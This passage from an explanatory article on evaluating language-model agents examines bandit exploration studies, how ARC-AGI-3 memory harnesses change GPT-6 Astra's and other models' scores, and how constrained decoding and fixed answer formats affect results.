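The greedy rule picks blue. UCB picks red, the only arm that has never won, because a single loss is weak evidence. Thompson sampling picks blue a little more than half the time. The UCB result also depends on the size of the bonus. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use $\sqrt{1/n}$, which works well in practice, and with that bonus the values are 1.24, 1.21 and 1.00, so UCB picks blue as well. (Which version makes a fair opponent is a separate question.)

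A model that picks blue here may therefore be greedy or may be following a good exploration strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to diagnose GPT-3.5 from single decisions. They showed it histories of 30 rounds and counted how often it chose the arm with the fewest presses. UCB chose that arm 46% of the time on histories from random play but 9% of the time on its own histories, so there was no clear standard to compare the model with. Whole episodes take more compute to run but are much easier to interpret.

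The evaluator also has to choose how to present the history. A raw log of the same six rounds might look like this:

```
blue button, reward 1
green button, reward 0
blue button, reward 0
red button, reward 0
green button, reward 1
blue button, reward 1
```

And this is a summary:

```
blue button: pressed 3 times, average reward 0.67
green button: pressed 2 times, average reward 0.50
red button: pressed 1 time, average reward 0.00
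```

The summary contains everything that the greedy rule, UCB and Thompson sampling use. The model doesn't have to count or divide, and leaving out the order of the presses implies that the order doesn't matter. A summary can also show untried options, which don't appear in a raw log. In the summaries of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a button that the agent has never pressed still gets its own line, with a count of zero.

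### The 2024 experiments

The 32 prompts in the 2024 study combine five two-way choices. The scenario is either buttons or advertisements, the framing is neutral or contains a hint, and the history is a raw log or a summary. The model answers with either one arm or a probability for each arm, and in the second case the harness samples an arm from those probabilities. The prompt either requires the answer alone or allows a chain of thought first.

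Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Most episodes used the five-arm bandit with the gap of 0.2 and lasted 100 rounds. They ran GPT-3.5 for 20 episodes per setup and the other two models usually for 10. Because GPT-4 was expensive and slow, they tested it on only ten representative setups, counting different temperatures as separate setups.

They looked for two kinds of failure. A suffix failure is an episode in which the agent never presses the best arm after some point, usually the halfway mark. In a uniform-like failure, the agent keeps pressing all the arms about equally often and never uses what it has learned. To detect uniform-like failures, they multiplied the share of presses that went to the least-pressed arm by the number of arms. The result is 1 if the presses are perfectly even and 0 if the agent left at least one arm untried.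 For a good algorithm, it falls as the episode goes on.

The table gives GPT-4's results in the buttons scenario. Median reward is scaled so that always pressing a worse arm earns 0 on average and always pressing the best arm earns 1. The last column is the share of rounds in which the agent pressed an arm with the highest average reward so far.

| Agent | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness | Greedy choices |
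|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| Basic + distribution over arms | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Basic + chain of thought | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic + summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
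| Basic + hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Hint + summary + chain of thought | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 | 88% |
| The same, with a distribution | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Hint + summary + chain of thought, requested twice | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

Only the setup in the last row avoided both failures. Adding the hint, the summary or the chain of thought alone to the basic prompt did not reduce suffix failures. The last row differs from the first "hint + summary + chain of thought" row only in that it repeats the request for reasoning at the end of the user message. Krishnamurthy and colleagues added this sentence because GPT-4 often ignored the request in the system message. With it, suffix failures fell from three runs in ten to none. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an evaluator who asks for a chain of thought should check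 that the model writes one.

The only prompt that worked included the hint, but the study doesn't establish that GPT-4 needed it. The study never tested GPT-4 with a summary and a reliable chain of thought but without the hint.

Asking GPT-4 for a probability distribution over the arms replaced suffix failures with a failure to settle on the best arm. The reason for asking was that a model might know a good mix of arms but be unable to choose among them at random. Models still have this problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports clear failures of randomness when models draw a number from a set, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off drew 42 every time. Having the harness draw from the model's distribution solves this and makes suffix failures very unlikely. If a model gives every arm at least a 10% chance in each round, the probability of missing the best arm for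 50 rounds in a row is at most about 0.5%. But GPT-4 kept spreading its presses nearly evenly, and it still hadn't narrowed them down in a longer test of 200 rounds.

The same request for a distribution gave a strange result in the advertisement scenario. GPT-3.5 played the task with eight differently worded prompts, and all eight had identical figures on all four statistics, with suffix failures in 70% of the episodes. The prompts would be unlikely to agree so exactly if the model were responding to their content. The figures are consistent with an agent that shows the same advertisement in every round. The model may have put all its probability on one option, or the harness may have failed to read the distributions and used a default. Only the raw replies could show which happened, so they are worth keeping.

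### Why reward was misleading

Judged by reward, several of the failing prompts look better than UCB. GPT-4 had a median of 0.63 with the basic prompt and 0.70 at temperature 1, compared with 0.55 for UCB. This happened because GPT-4 found the best button early in some episodes and pressed it almost every time, but hardly pressed it at all in the others. With only ten episodes, the median depends heavily on which group is larger. Luck in the payouts adds more noise. Even if an agent presses the same button 100 times, its reward has a standard deviation of about 0.25 on this scale, which is more than the difference between UCB and the greedy rule.

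A hundred rounds is also too short to show the full benefit of exploration. An agent stuck on a worse arm loses 0.2 on every press until the episode ends, whereas UCB makes most of its wrong presses early. The medians in the table correspond to a regret of about 9 for UCB and 12 for the greedy rule. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran a bandit with the same gap for 500 rounds and found average regrets of 17.6 for UCB and 48.5 for the greedy rule. GPT-4 also lost its advantage when Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the basic prompt to 500 rounds, earning far less than UCB.

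This is why they relied on suffix failures, which show up in short episodes and predict losses in long ones. Chen and colleagues provide a later example of the same problem. They trained small Qwen models on bandits until their average regret was about as low as UCB's, but the trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to give up on the best arm early. Their average regret was still low because they exploited well in the other episodes.

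Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested how much the summary mattered by running the successful prompt for 200 rounds, 40 times with the summary and 40 times with a raw log. Suffix failures rose from 3% with the summary to 12% with the log. Reward was again higher in the condition with more failures, at 0.65 with the log and 0.54 with the summary. The difference in failures is one episode against five, which would happen by chance about one time in five, so by itself it is fairly weak evidence. The other statistics support it, though, because with the log GPT-4 spread its presses much less evenly and stayed with one arm for longer stretches.

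### Was the ability GPT-4's or the prompt's?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues give two interpretations of the 2024 result. One is that GPT-4 could already explore but needed a careful prompt to do so. The other is that the summary in the prompt did part of the task for GPT-4, which might fail where nobody can write such a summary.

Later work lets us identify which part of the task the prompt helped with. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), Harris and Slivkins, who both took part in the 2024 study, tested exploitation alone. They gave models a raw log with the same number of presses for each of five buttons and asked for the button with the highest average, a task that requires only counting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, and did worse with longer logs and closer averages. GPT-5-mini was right every time.

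This fits the last column of the table. With a raw log and the basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the arm with the best average in only 52% of rounds, compared with 99% when it had the summary. But its suffix failures stayed high, at 60%, because it now behaved almost exactly like the greedy rule, which fails about half the time. The summary therefore fixed GPT-4's exploitation but didn't improve its exploration. GPT-4 explored only when it also had the hint and reliably wrote out its reasoning. That prompt doesn't calculate a bonus for uncertainty or name an arm to try, so this part of the skill seems to have come from the model, though the hint indicated which body of knowledge to use.

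Both readings are partly right. The prompt supplied the averages, but GPT-4 decided to return to an arm with a lower average. How much of the solution a summary provides depends on the model. GPT-5-mini can compute the averages itself, so a summary of a five-arm bandit probably helps it very little.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Park and colleagues also got GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed on the same bandit by processing the history differently. They used a distribution over arms, a chain of thought and a log that weighted each result according to how likely the agent had been to choose that arm. Without the weighting, GPT-4 spread its presses too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. This supports the claim that older models needed someone to process the history for them, and makes it less likely that they needed one particular prompt.

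Such processing gets harder as tasks grow. In a contextual bandit, the payout also depends on a context that changes each round, such as which user is visiting a website. The agent may see each combination of context and arm only once or twice, so a table of averages summarizes almost nothing. Harris and Slivkins found that showing the model only the past rounds with the most similar contexts, or averages over groups of similar contexts, helped on medium-sized numerical problems. On a text-based problem where the payouts did not follow a straight-line formula, GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression, which itself picked the right action only about 70% of the time.

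### Asking for exploration, and hinting by accident

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested the effect of asking for exploration directly by comparing two versions of a single sentence. Both tell the model to maximize total reward, but the implicit version adds "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", while the explicit one adds "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandits with three and five arms and random payout probabilities. Models given the implicit version often committed early to a worse arm. GPT-4 with the explicit version had the lowest regret of any model. On bandits with two arms, it did about as well as the standard algorithms when the gap between the arms' payout probabilities was 0.4 or more, but not when it was 0.2.

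Sasso and colleagues conclude that these models don't infer the need to explore unless someone tells them. That may be right, but the implicit sentence, taken literally, is an instruction to pull the best arm, which is what the greedy rule tries to do. Some of the difference may therefore come from a bad hint in that prompt rather than a good hint in the other. A third version that stopped after "maximize the total reward" would have separated the two effects.

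The same models also received hints of increasing detail in a 5×5 grid where the agent couldn't see the reward's location. The first prompt contained only a request for the next action, the second included an instruction to think about the next steps, and the third included an instruction to use the record of visited cells to find unexplored areas. The models did better with the two more detailed prompts, but they still kept returning to cells they had already searched. So a model can be given the right strategy and still fail to carry it out over many moves.

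Austin and colleagues tried stronger wording on newer models. To the prompt that had worked for GPT-4, which included a summary of average rewards, they added a warning that the names of the arms might be misleading. Another version also included the sentence "Make sure to explore". Together, the two additions clearly raised the number of arms that the models tried. They usually lowered regret when the names were misleading, but usually raised it when the names were helpful, because the models used presses to check what they had already guessed correctly. The number of distinct arms tried is therefore not a reliable measure of skill.

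The names were the main subject of that study. With random strings such as f4tjo5 as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15, on a scale where 0 is always choosing the best arm and 1 always choosing the worst. UCB also had 0.15. Austin and colleagues then named the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the first and last swapped:

| Model, bandit scenario | Random names | Truthful ranks | Swapped ranks |
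|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Qwen3-32B easily beat UCB with truthful names and came close to the worst possible score with swapped ones. Neither result reflects how well it learns from rewards, because the rewards had no noise and trying each arm once was enough to find the best. The names affected Gemini much less. Still, in a clothing recommendation task that described the users and the climate, its regret was 0.07 when names that drew on general knowledge were helpful and 0.56 when they were misleading.

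Meaningful action or product names can act as hints even though they appear in the list of actions and not in the advice, and evaluators can easily include them by accident. If a game has actions called "attack" and "wait", or a shop has a product called "premium", the model can guess at the answer before its first move. Meaningless names remove that help. Meaningful names are appropriate if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model uses its general knowledge, but a dedicated algorithm such as UCB can't use them, so comparing it with the model no longer measures exploration alone.

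The scenario described in the prompt can also act as a hint. OLMo had a regret of 0.29 with random names when the prompt described the task as a multi-armed bandit, and 0.47 when the same task was about choosing fields to farm or clothes to recommend. OLMo apparently has some knowledge of bandit strategy that it uses only when the prompt identifies the problem as a bandit.

### Whether the old failures persist

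Suffix failures do occur in small models. Gurjar and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B for 20 episodes of 500 rounds at each temperature. At temperatures 0 and 0.7, it had suffix failures in 90% of episodes, compared with about 1% for UCB. It also chose the best arm in exactly 10% of all rounds, which means that it chose that arm every time in two episodes and never in the other 18. At temperature 1, the failure rate was still 85%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 eliminated suffix failures, but the model then produced more invalid actions and its regret was about twice UCB's.

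Stronger models do better, but the evidence is less direct. GPT-5-mini reads a raw log perfectly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matches UCB on an easy bandit with neutral names. None of these studies tests a leading reasoning model on the 2024 experiment, which used coin-flip rewards and a gap of 0.2. GPT-4's failure may well have disappeared in leading models, since current models reason by default and can do the arithmetic, but this is an inference.

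Recent models misjudge exploration in larger problems. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a laboratory that searches for a good protein. Each candidate is a string of four letters, and only 7% of the 160,000 possible strings work at all. The agent has 15 rounds of four noisy measurements, so it has to choose between trying a new candidate and measuring a promising one again. At the end it names one candidate and is scored only on that candidate's true quality.

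Five models were tested without tools and compared with simple scripted strategies. On an artificial set of candidates, two scripts without inside information used 24% and 38% of their measurements to remeasure candidates. DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 used between 75% and 94%. GPT-6.1 Sol was closest to the scripts at 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14%, so it often chose a winner from one lucky reading. All five models ended with a worse candidate than the simpler script, but the differences in quality were small: the models scored 7.62 to 7.76, and the script scored 7.87.

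Karim and Keon then tried two kinds of help that had mattered in 2024 on the three models that repeated too much. One was a summary with the number of readings for each candidate, their average and its margin of error. The other was a note on the structure of the problem, including that neighbours of a working candidate are more likely to work. Neither changed the share of repeats by more than five percentage points, and in half the cases the share went up.

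This result seems to contradict the 2024 study, and Karim and Keon contrast the two, but the models had different problems. In the 2024 study, the summary helped GPT-4 mainly by showing it which arm had the best average. These three models already chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but they struggled to find new ones to measure. The simulation rejected most of the names they came up with. This problem can't arise in a bandit with five buttons, because the prompt lists every option.

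The help that worked was a list of ten untried candidates, which sharply reduced repeats in all three models. On real protein data with scrambled names, two of the models hardly searched at all without the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of 3.9 different candidates in an episode, and DeepSeek V3.1 tried 2.4. With the list, their final choices improved by more than three points on a scale with a maximum of 8.762, which closed most of the gap to the script. However, much of the search is then done for the agent, because a small statistical model fitted to the agent's own readings ranks the candidates, and each candidate is one letter away from one of the agent's three best.

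Harris and Slivkins found that models can propose good options when the options have meaningful names. They asked Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-7B to pick ten films out of 1,682 and let UCB choose among those ten for 1,000 rounds. The rewards were about 672 for Qwen-2.5's films and 735 for Mistral-7B's, compared with 570 for ten random films. In the protein task, Karim and Keon scrambled the letters so that no model could answer from memory, but this also stopped models from using the general knowledge that such proposals depend on. A model's apparent ability to propose options can therefore depend on whether the evaluator leaves meaningful names in the prompt.

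Rewording the prompt had little effect on these results. Telling the models that they worked in a laboratory lowered the share of repeats by at most ten percentage points. One other rewording passed a test that Karim and Keon had preregistered, but its effect nearly disappeared when they repeated the test with new random seeds.

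## Deciding what the model remembers between moves

A language model carries nothing over from one move to the next except what the harness puts in the next prompt. In chess this matters little, because the board shows almost everything a player needs. In a bandit, the harness can replace the log with a table of averages, because the evaluator knows in advance which facts matter. Neither approach works when the player has to discover the game's rules, because the current screen doesn't show them and an evaluator's summary of the useful facts would reveal them. The evaluator therefore needs a general policy for what to keep. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one memory policy and 98.6% under another, with the same games and reasoning effort.

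### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. The prompt tells the player to win but not how. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the first level is an easy tutorial and that later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

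In the game ar25, for example, one key moves a blue shape three cells to the left and an orange shape three cells to the right. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had identified by the fifth frame that the shapes mirror each other about column 31, and it finished the level in 24 actions. In level 2, the player can also move the mirror line.

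The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the level earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 115%. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline, so finishing a level just in time earns 4%. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. With twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 10%.

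Poor memory lowers this score in two ways. An agent that repeats an experiment because it no longer has the result uses extra actions, and the square magnifies the penalty for them. It may also never finish the late levels, which carry the most weight. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so working out the same rule again before every move takes time and money but doesn't lower the score.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They received the same prompt as the models and played each game once. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people finished each one. On the public games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only 2 of 14 players finished the game bp35. Since $h$ is the median among people who completed the level, players who got stuck don't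 affect it, so a score of 100% is well above the typical participant's. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### What the model still knows at move 60

Suppose a model has worked out the mirror rule in ar25 by frame 5 and is trying to use it on level 2 at move 60. The memory policy determines what the model still remembers.

If the harness sends only the current observation, the model has the shapes' positions but no record of how they got there or which keys it has tried. It can't infer the mirror rule from one frame. This is less of a problem in Agentick's memoryless harness because the prompt includes the objective and a list of actions.

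A full log contains every frame and every move, so it keeps the evidence for the rule. But the model has to find and interpret that evidence again unless the log also includes the model's earlier conclusions. Full logs are also long. OpenAI's models use about one token per grid cell, so a frame takes at least 4,096 tokens. By move 100, the prompt contains over 400,000 tokens, and the model has processed about 20 million across all the prompts so far.

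Rolling truncation keeps the log to a fixed length by deleting the oldest messages. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, as OpenAI described it in July 2026, did this at 175,000 characters, enough for at most 42 frames. The frames that revealed the mirror rule would be gone before move 50. One late level of the game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level while still playing it. The Duck, a system that won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for 2026, also deletes its oldest messages, but it stores the game state as variables in a running Python session, which presumably survive the deletion.

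Notes are much shorter than frames. The note "The shapes mirror each other about column 31" takes about a dozen tokens, whereas the two frames that show it take more than 8,000. GPT-6 Astra writes very compact notes. In the game s5i5, it wrote `rotate=(49,18)` to remember which cell rotates a part when clicked. Some harnesses store notes more permanently. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes one in which the model stores memories and reusable skills and can revise its own prompt.

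Notes help only if the model writes down the right thing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a mistaken theory that persisted across levels of the game ka59. Claude Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleports the active character. Level 2 required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept building on its theory of the click and never recovered. If a model's notes record only its theory, this kind of error is hard to correct, because the frames that contradict the theory may be gone.

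Keeping the model's private reasoning between moves preserves more of its thinking. Most current models reason before they reply, and the company's servers can keep that text for the next move. At move 60 the model would still have the mirror rule, the ideas it had rejected, and its plan for the next few moves. But the text takes up space in the model's context, and it can keep faulty arguments in view along with good ones. Because the evaluator can't read the reasoning, they may also be unable to tell from a replay why the model made a move.

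With compaction, the model would work from a summary of its older moves. A good summary of ar25 would contain the mirror rule and leave out most of the frames. But it might omit a detail that seemed unimportant on level 1 and matters on level 4, which is how ARC-AGI-3 builds its difficulty. Unlike truncation, compaction can preserve an old fact without the model having to repeat it.

### OpenAI's test in July 2026

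ARC Prize's standard harness combines several of these policies. It sends the frames, the moves and the model's visible replies, truncates the log, and deletes private reasoning after every move, so the only lasting record of the model's thinking is what it writes in its replies. The original prompt hinted at this with a statement that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", which left them without notes for later moves. On 1 June 2026 it changed the prompt to say explicitly that the context carries forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, was almost certainly one of them. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% under the new prompt, so the increase reflects both a better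 model and a better prompt.

The missing notes also offer another explanation for how GPT-5.5 played. ARC Prize's analysis of its replays found that it named the mirror effect in ar25 but then kept wondering whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to difficulty in compressing observations into a theory. But any player who loses the argument that settled a question is likely to ask the question again. (ARC Prize used a special mode for this analysis that drew out more explicit descriptions, so GPT-5.5 may have had more notes there than in its official run.)

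OpenAI tested the effect of memory by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, first with the official harness and then through its own API with retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and output tokens fell to about a sixth. In one game, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past level 1, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI says the model thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It gives no score for retained reasoning or compaction alone, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

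ARC Prize measured the official 7.8% on the semi-private games, so it belongs to a different comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Claude's score also came from the semi-private games, with the standard harness, so the two scores differ in both games and memory policy. The difference in games is hard to correct for, because ARC Prize's technical report calls the public games easier, while its current testing policy calls them harder.

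### ARC Prize's test in September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. One was the standard harness. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses the provider's compaction. ARC Prize announced it as new in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, so the July scores of Sol and Opus 5 predate it. ARC Prize published results for every level of reasoning effort:

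| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
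| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 35.9 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%, and lowered the cost by about a third. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The widely quoted 99.9% comes from high effort, where the standard score was 54.8%, so comparing it with 62.7% changes both the harness and the effort level. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the small difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is not evidence that high effort works better than maximum effort.

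With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. The memory policy may explain this odd result. With reasoning switched off, the model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness deletes. As effort increases further, the moves and notes eventually become good enough to make up for the loss. An evaluator could check this explanation by comparing the lengths of the visible replies at the two settings.

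The bottom row also helps separate the effects of the two settings that OpenAI tested together. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. In that case, most of the gain must have come from compaction or some other difference between the two harnesses. But this result is for one model, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have depended more on its private reasoning.

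### Did the standard harness change?

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, provided that the standard harness stayed the same between July and September.

The setup seems to have stayed much the same. ARC Prize announced its change of prompt in June, before it published Sol's result. In both the July and September descriptions, the model carries forward its visible notes but loses its private reasoning. It is unclear how long the notes last. OpenAI described a harness that deleted whole messages once the log was full, so a note would survive only if the model kept repeating it. ARC Prize wrote in September that the model can keep its notes throughout a game. Both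 accounts can be true if the model repeats its notes, but a harness that protected notes from deletion would help the model more.

Spending limits may also have differed. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, and in June the organization said it would add a hard cost limit for each game. All six of Astra's standard runs cost more than $26,000. If a limit cut some of Sol's games short, part of Astra's lead comes from a larger budget. The larger budget probably doesn't explain most of an eightfold increase, since Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July with the standard harness.

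### Other companies' models

Anthropic's models probably benefit from the adapter too, based on results from November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It was the first model to reach 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, but 97.72% in the list in ARC Prize's *Results*. That list doesn't name the harness, but its figures for OpenAI's models match their adapter scores, so Fable's score there probably comes from an adapter as well.

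| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (probably) | 18.7 |

OpenAI's models gained more points than Fable, which had less room to improve. Fable closed 89% of the gap between its standard score and 100%, compared with 96% for GPT-6 Astra and all of it for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% on the same list, but without a standard score for comparison, we can't tell how much of that depends on the harness.

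The choice of harness also changes which company's model scores higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points with the standard harness and trails it by about two with the adapters. The two-point gap is too small to mean much, because both models score so close to the maximum with the adapters that ARC-AGI-3 can hardly distinguish them. The standard harness still leaves room for a difference.

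### A shared interface or the provider's settings

ARC Prize defends its minimal shared interface by arguing that it gives players all the information they need, and that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The interface also keeps engineering around the model from affecting the score. This matters because a hand-built harness greatly changed Claude Opus 4.6's result on one game but had no effect on another.

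OpenAI argues that the standard harness tests its models under conditions they were neither trained for nor normally used in, because both their training and OpenAI's products rely on retained reasoning and compaction. The comparison with human players supports this argument, although OpenAI doesn't rely on it. ARC Prize takes care to give people and models the same information, but people can remember their reasoning from earlier moves, whereas the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move.

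A shared interface can also affect companies' models differently. With the original prompt, GPT and Gemini models wrote no notes, while other models did. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older programming interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. If so, some models had better memory than others under the same harness.

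Provider settings also create a fairness problem because each company's compaction works differently and outsiders can't inspect it. In response to OpenAI's July test, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that a company developed for other purposes and offers to all its customers. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons uneven, but considers this acceptable if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost.

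It seems sensible to treat retained reasoning and compaction differently from a harness written around particular games. Neither feature contains advice about ARC-AGI-3, and TNW points out that any developer can use them. With a game-specific harness, some of the score is due to the work of the harness's author.

OpenAI has a stake in the result. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That is a reason to be careful with the July test, which OpenAI ran itself on public games with its own implementation. The September results are stronger evidence because ARC Prize ran both harnesses on games it keeps private and still found a large effect.

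ARC Prize decided to publish and label both scores, but its list of results shows only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and leaves out the harness. Sol's 7.78% from July and GPT-6's 99.95% from September appear in the same column, which invites the comparison that TNW had to correct.

The standard score compares models under a shared interface, while the adapter score better reflects how people use them. The standard score measures rule discovery and note-taking together, so a low one doesn't show which of them failed. The adapter score is the better test of whether a model can discover the rules. GPT-6 Astra's standard score was 62.7%, but its adapter score on the same games was 98.6%, so the lower score can't mean that the model was unable to understand more than a third of the material.

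## Requiring a fixed answer format

A model's move is hard to extract from a free-form reply. For example, "I'd go up, because the door on the left is locked" mentions two directions, and a parser that takes the last one would choose left instead of up. Most evaluators therefore require a fixed format, such as a bare move (a single integer in Agentick), a JSON object, or a tool call with the move as an argument.

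A required format can lower a score in three ways. The instruction may change how the model works on the problem, for example by making it write less. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, may lead the model to produce text it would rarely produce otherwise. The parser may also miss a correct answer in the reply. The final score doesn't show which of these problems occurred, though each has a different remedy (a new prompt, no constraint, or a better parser, respectively).

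### What constrained decoding does to a reply

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

$$p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_C} p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $V_C$ is the set of tokens that the format allows at this point, and $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to them. Suppose a reply must be JSON, which starts with a brace, and the model is choosing among three first tokens:

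| First token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---:|---:|
| `The` | 70% | 0% |
| `First` | 28% | 0% |
| `{` | 2% | 100% |

The model now continues from an opening it would otherwise have produced one time in fifty. The answer omits any explanation that would have followed "First" unless the format has a field for it.

The mask also checks only the next token, which can change the agent's move. Suppose the harness accepts only "go north" and "open door", and the model gives "go" a probability of 60% and "open" 40%. After "go", it gives most of the probability to "back", which isn't a legal move here, and only 10% to "north". After "open", it gives "door" 90%. Without a constraint, the model would write "open door" 36% of the time, "go north" 6% of the time, and something invalid otherwise. With the mask, "go" keeps its 60% because it can begin a legal move, and "north" is then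 the only way to continue. The agent therefore goes north 60% of the time, although the unconstrained model is six times as likely to write "open door". A harness that instead asked again after each invalid reply would get "open door" 86% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer, its probability becomes

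$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. In the example, "open door" indeed rises from 36% to 40%. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, that an unreadable reply counts as wrong, and that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. A harness with retries breaks the second assumption. A mask that applies from the first token breaks the third, because it affects the reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues' own analysis shows that the effect can then go either way.

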